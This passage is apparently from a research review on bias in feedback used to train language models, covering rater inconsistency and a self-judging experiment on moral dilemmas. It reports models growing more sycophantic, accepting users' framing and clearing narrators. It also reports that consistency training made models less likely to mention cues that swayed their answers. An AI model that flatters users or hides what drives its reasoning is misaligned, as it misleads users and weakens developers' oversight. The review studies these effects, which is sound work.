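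This bias might do less harm in training than the table suggests. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise labels reveal only the differences between scores, so a labeler equally lenient toward every answer would teach the model nothing false. But in the first test the judge accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected, so it had lost much of its ability to tell good answers from bad. When a labeler chooses between (A) and (B), the corresponding risk is that (A) usually wins in the training examples. Shuffling the answers would turn that bias into random error.

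### The same scrutiny for human labels

A developer who used only one wording of the disease problem would collect thousands of human labels with the same tilt. It is therefore doubtful that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias", as the survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it. The survey describes AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias, which fits the evidence above.

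Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of human feedback. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one, 100 people had rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

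Nobody rated the same request twice in that collection, so the 16.7% can't be compared with how often raters changed their answers to an identical request. Much of the inconsistency could be the kind of wavering that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in their retest. The figure also comes from only three pairs, so it depends heavily on which requests happened to be similar.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But it isn't clear that the inconsistent raters are the biased ones. A rater who gives every dangerous request 100 never contradicts themselves, so strict raters may look consistent because they stay at the top of the scale. The researchers also leave open whether removing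 raters would produce a better preference model.

Bias can also come from raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. The paper proposes this hypothesis and a plan to test it, but reports no measurements yet. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is similar work. The time-of-day effect that Cellini and colleagues found makes it plausible that a rater's state has some influence, though a much milder one.

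Their worked example shows how a small bias in the labels could become a larger one in the trained model. Suppose that strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely in each. Labels that would have split evenly now favor the comforting answer 53–47 overall, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. In the idealised formula, the trained model would then give the comforting answer 65% of the time at β = 0.2 and 77% at β = 0.1.

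Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift, and raters' similar working conditions would make it harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error on an even split is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, so an audit would probably miss a shift of three points. Their most direct test is to check whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, which requires records that the companies and their contractors hold.

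## A model trained on its own judgments of moral arguments

A developer can train a model on its own judgments, without a separate labeler. Three researchers at Google DeepMind did this with moral arguments in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well. After training, the model's verdicts depended less on the order of the options. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted users' assumptions more often, and did slightly worse at finding the morals of fables.

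### Consistent judges and valid judges

A judge is *consistent* if its verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and *valid* if its verdict tracks what it is supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test judges by measuring two rates. *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity* is the share of relevant edits that change it. In the case of the daughter who tells her father that his dead dog is fine, listing "unacceptable" before "acceptable" is an irrelevant edit, while adding that she lied to hide her part in the dog's death is a relevant one.

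The judge from the first section who calls every act acceptable has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Chen and colleagues prove that the two rates are independent, so a researcher can't infer one from the other. They also had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. When they compared the models at an invariance of at least 90%, the models changed their verdicts after only 32% of the relevant edits.

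A judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would score perfectly on both rates, because it would still change its verdict exactly when it should. Checking a judge's validity therefore also requires tests with a known right answer, which are rare in ethics.

### Eight answers and 56 comparisons

The DeepMind researchers used a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 to find dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Their instructions gave the example of a man who can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. The model wrote each dilemma as a logical premise and two duties. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This check removed dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156 of the 185.

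A much smaller Gemma 4 model, with about 4 billion parameters, argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, making 780 prompts. Training on each prompt had five steps:

1. The small model writes eight answers.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons. It considers 15 aspects of argument quality and then names the better answer overall.
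3. An answer wins a pair only if the model prefers it in both orders. If the preference reverses with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. The wins and ties give each answer a strength score.
5. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score, minus a penalty for length, is above the average of the other seven.

The strength scores come from a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

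chance that X beats Y = eˣ / (eˣ + ν·eʸ)

Here x and y are the strengths of the two answers, and ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. If ν is 2 and the answers are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third.

A judge that always picked the first answer would produce 28 ties, so all eight answers would get the same strength score and the model would learn nothing from the judge's position effect. But the tie rule doesn't train the judge to stop favoring a position, because the reward goes to the answers, not the comparisons. The judge still changes throughout training because it is the model being trained.

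### The judge against human raters

Before relying on the small model as a judge, the researchers compared it with people. They used the ratings from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), which covers about 30,000 short arguments on topics such as capital punishment. Ten people rated each argument by saying whether they would recommend it to a friend for a speech, regardless of their own opinion. An argument's score is the share who said yes, with more weight on raters who tended to agree with others.

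The researchers gave the small and large Gemma models 15,000 pairs of these arguments, each in both orders. In the table, a judge is right if it chose the argument with the higher human score. The table leaves out pairs on which the judge was undecided. The second column comes from an earlier test by Gretz and colleagues, in which panels of seven people chose between two arguments.

| Gap between the two human scores | Human panels right | Small judge right | Large judge right | Small judge reverses with order | Large judge reverses with order |
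|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 66% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 22.7% | 2.6% |

The two judges were about equally good when they reached a decision, choosing the higher-scored argument in 78.5% and 80.4% of those pairs overall. The small judge was undecided much more often (33.5% of pairs against 10.7%), mostly because its choice reversed when the two arguments were swapped. A judge choosing at random would reverse on half the pairs. The small judge reversed on nearly a quarter of the pairs where people had a strong preference. Some of these reversals could be random variation, because the judges ran at temperature 0.7 and the researchers do not report how often a judge's choice changed when the order stayed the same.

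The comparison with people only weakly supports using the judge in training. The human-written arguments were at most 210 characters long, or a sentence or two, while the model's own answers averaged about 780 words early in training. No people rated those answers. The human raters were also asked to set their opinions aside, so agreeing with them is evidence that the judge evaluates arguments well, but that ability may not carry over to deciding what is right.

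### What training changed

After the model had trained on the dilemmas twice, the researchers tested it on questions that were not in the training set. To test the effect of option order, they used the 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, a survey by Scherrer and colleagues.

Two other measures come from *ELEPHANT*, a test of flattery by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026). The first uses Reddit posts whose narrators the forum had judged not at fault, each paired with a version that GPT-4o retold from the other person's side. The model sees the two versions separately and says whether each narrator was at fault. This tests sensitivity, because a judge that blames the same person both times gives opposite answers, while a model that clears every narrator fails. The second measure is whether a reply accepts the user's framing. For example, one person asked if it was wrong to expect pay from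 a brother's business while caring for their sick mother. A reply that sympathises without questioning the expectation accepts the framing.

The test with right answers was *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), which turns 709 fables into multiple-choice questions. In one fable, a wolf promises a crane a reward for pulling a bone from his throat, then tells her to be content with having got her head out of his mouth. The right choice among five morals is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

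The last two columns of the table are for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Clears both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
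| Gives only indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Picks the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The fall in verdict flips is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the model disagrees with itself when the same prompt is repeated. A model that ignored the order and gave its usual verdict 92% of the time would also flip in about 14% of scenarios. At 97%, it would flip in about 6%. Training may therefore have made the model more decisive without making it less sensitive to order.

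The rates for accepting the user's framing depend heavily on which model scores the replies. The table shows the small model's scores of its own replies. The large Gemma model scored the same replies and found that 54.3% accepted the framing before training and 58.6% after. The two sets of scores agree only in showing an increase.

The drop on the fables is small, about 22 of 709, but its 95% interval (1.5 to 4.8 points) excludes zero. The drop might partly reflect worse recall, since Marcuzzo and colleagues think most models have probably seen the fables and their morals in training. Either way, training on moral arguments didn't improve the model's grasp of these stories.

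Training also made the model less decisive when it compared arguments. It was undecided on 47.3% of the human-written pairs, up from 33.5%, and its choice changed with the order of the arguments on 38.5%, up from 29.9%. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before (82.2% against 82.4%). Training therefore halved the flips in the model's own verdicts but made its comparisons of other people's arguments less stable, which a developer who tested only the verdicts would miss.

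### Why only one kind of sensitivity fell

The tie rule kept position effects out of the reward, but it can't fully explain the steadier verdicts, because training never included the same scenario with its options in two orders. The judge's preference for certain wording probably contributed more. Answers with more words like "must" and "should" scored higher, and these words became more common during training, while "because" and "though" became less common.

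As with Huang's decisive models, firmer preferences can make verdicts agree more often across orders even if the position effect hasn't changed. Suppose a model favours one option by odds of 4 to 1, and printing an option first doubles its odds. Its verdicts will differ between the two orders 37% of the time. If training strengthens the preference to 64 to 1, they will differ only 4% of the time. This would also explain why the model's comparisons didn't become steadier, since training never rewarded it for making them firmly.

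Nothing in the tournament discouraged the model from accepting a user's framing. All eight answers respond to the same account of the dilemma, which the judge also reads, so if every answer takes it at face value, none gains or loses by doing so. The researchers suggest that the habit of accepting the framing grew because the model was rewarded for reaching verdicts, which is easiest to do from the premises in the prompt. They didn't test whether the model accepted the framing more often as it became more decisive.

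The habit of siding with the narrator probably forms before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. By the end of the stage in which models learn to imitate example replies, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. A model that judges itself starts with the habits it learned in that stage, both as writer and as judge. The sycophancy scores didn't include siding with both narrators, so this is only indirect evidence about that habit.

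Training a model against one bias can leave another almost unchanged. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to answer questions that included a user's suggested answer as it had answered them without the suggestion. This cut the effect of suggestions by 86% on new tasks and reduced eight other biases by 37% on average. But when the model compared two answers, swapping their order still changed its choice 49% of the time, down from 51%. The questions tested facts and reasoning, not morals.

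A later experiment on two open models was less encouraging. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in one model, the same method did not reduce the average of the biases not targeted in training, and it made one of those biases worse. Both models also became less likely to mention the misleading cue when it changed their answer, which would have made the remaining bias harder for a developer to spot in their reasoning.

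Correcting some inconsistencies also requires a moral decision. If a model clears both narrators, training it to blame only one means deciding which one is at fault. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing a bias therefore doesn't make a model neutral. Their argument is weak for option order, because a developer can average the model's judgments across the two orders without deciding who is right.

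### Four examples in place of training

The untrained model became steadier than the trained one when given just four examples. The researchers chose the examples to show consistent verdicts across different forms of a question and replies that did not flatter the user. The model's flip rate fell to 2.1%, and it cleared both narrators much less often. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies and called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the examples.

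Even four random examples cut the flip rate to 4.3%, but they left the model slightly more likely to clear both narrators. The flip rate may have fallen partly because the model avoided more of the questions. With random examples, it called 30.3% of the ambiguous scenarios irresolvable, up from 16.0%, and that answer is the same whichever option comes first. The trained model called 19.1% irresolvable, so this could also account for some of its improvement, though not all. A low flip rate is therefore easy to get in several ways, some of which make the model less useful.

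### One small model and no human comparison

The experiment used one small model, trained for two passes through the data. One variant replaced the novels with invented dilemmas, and another also trained the model's written reasoning. Both reduced flips about as much as the original and were more likely to clear both narrators, so the pattern doesn't depend on the novels. But each version ran only once, and the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs. No version used a separate, fixed judge, so we can't tell whether the problems come from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general.

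No human raters judged the reordered scenarios or both tellings of the conflicts. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would side with only one narrator, but GPT-4o's retelling may have made the other person look better than the original post did. The model also had to choose between two labels, so if it thought nobody was at fault, it had to find neither narrator at fault. Some of the 44% may therefore be reasonable.

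Two passes are also too few to show whether the share of replies that accept the user's framing would level off or keep rising with more training. That depends on how much of the tendency carries over from each pass to the next.
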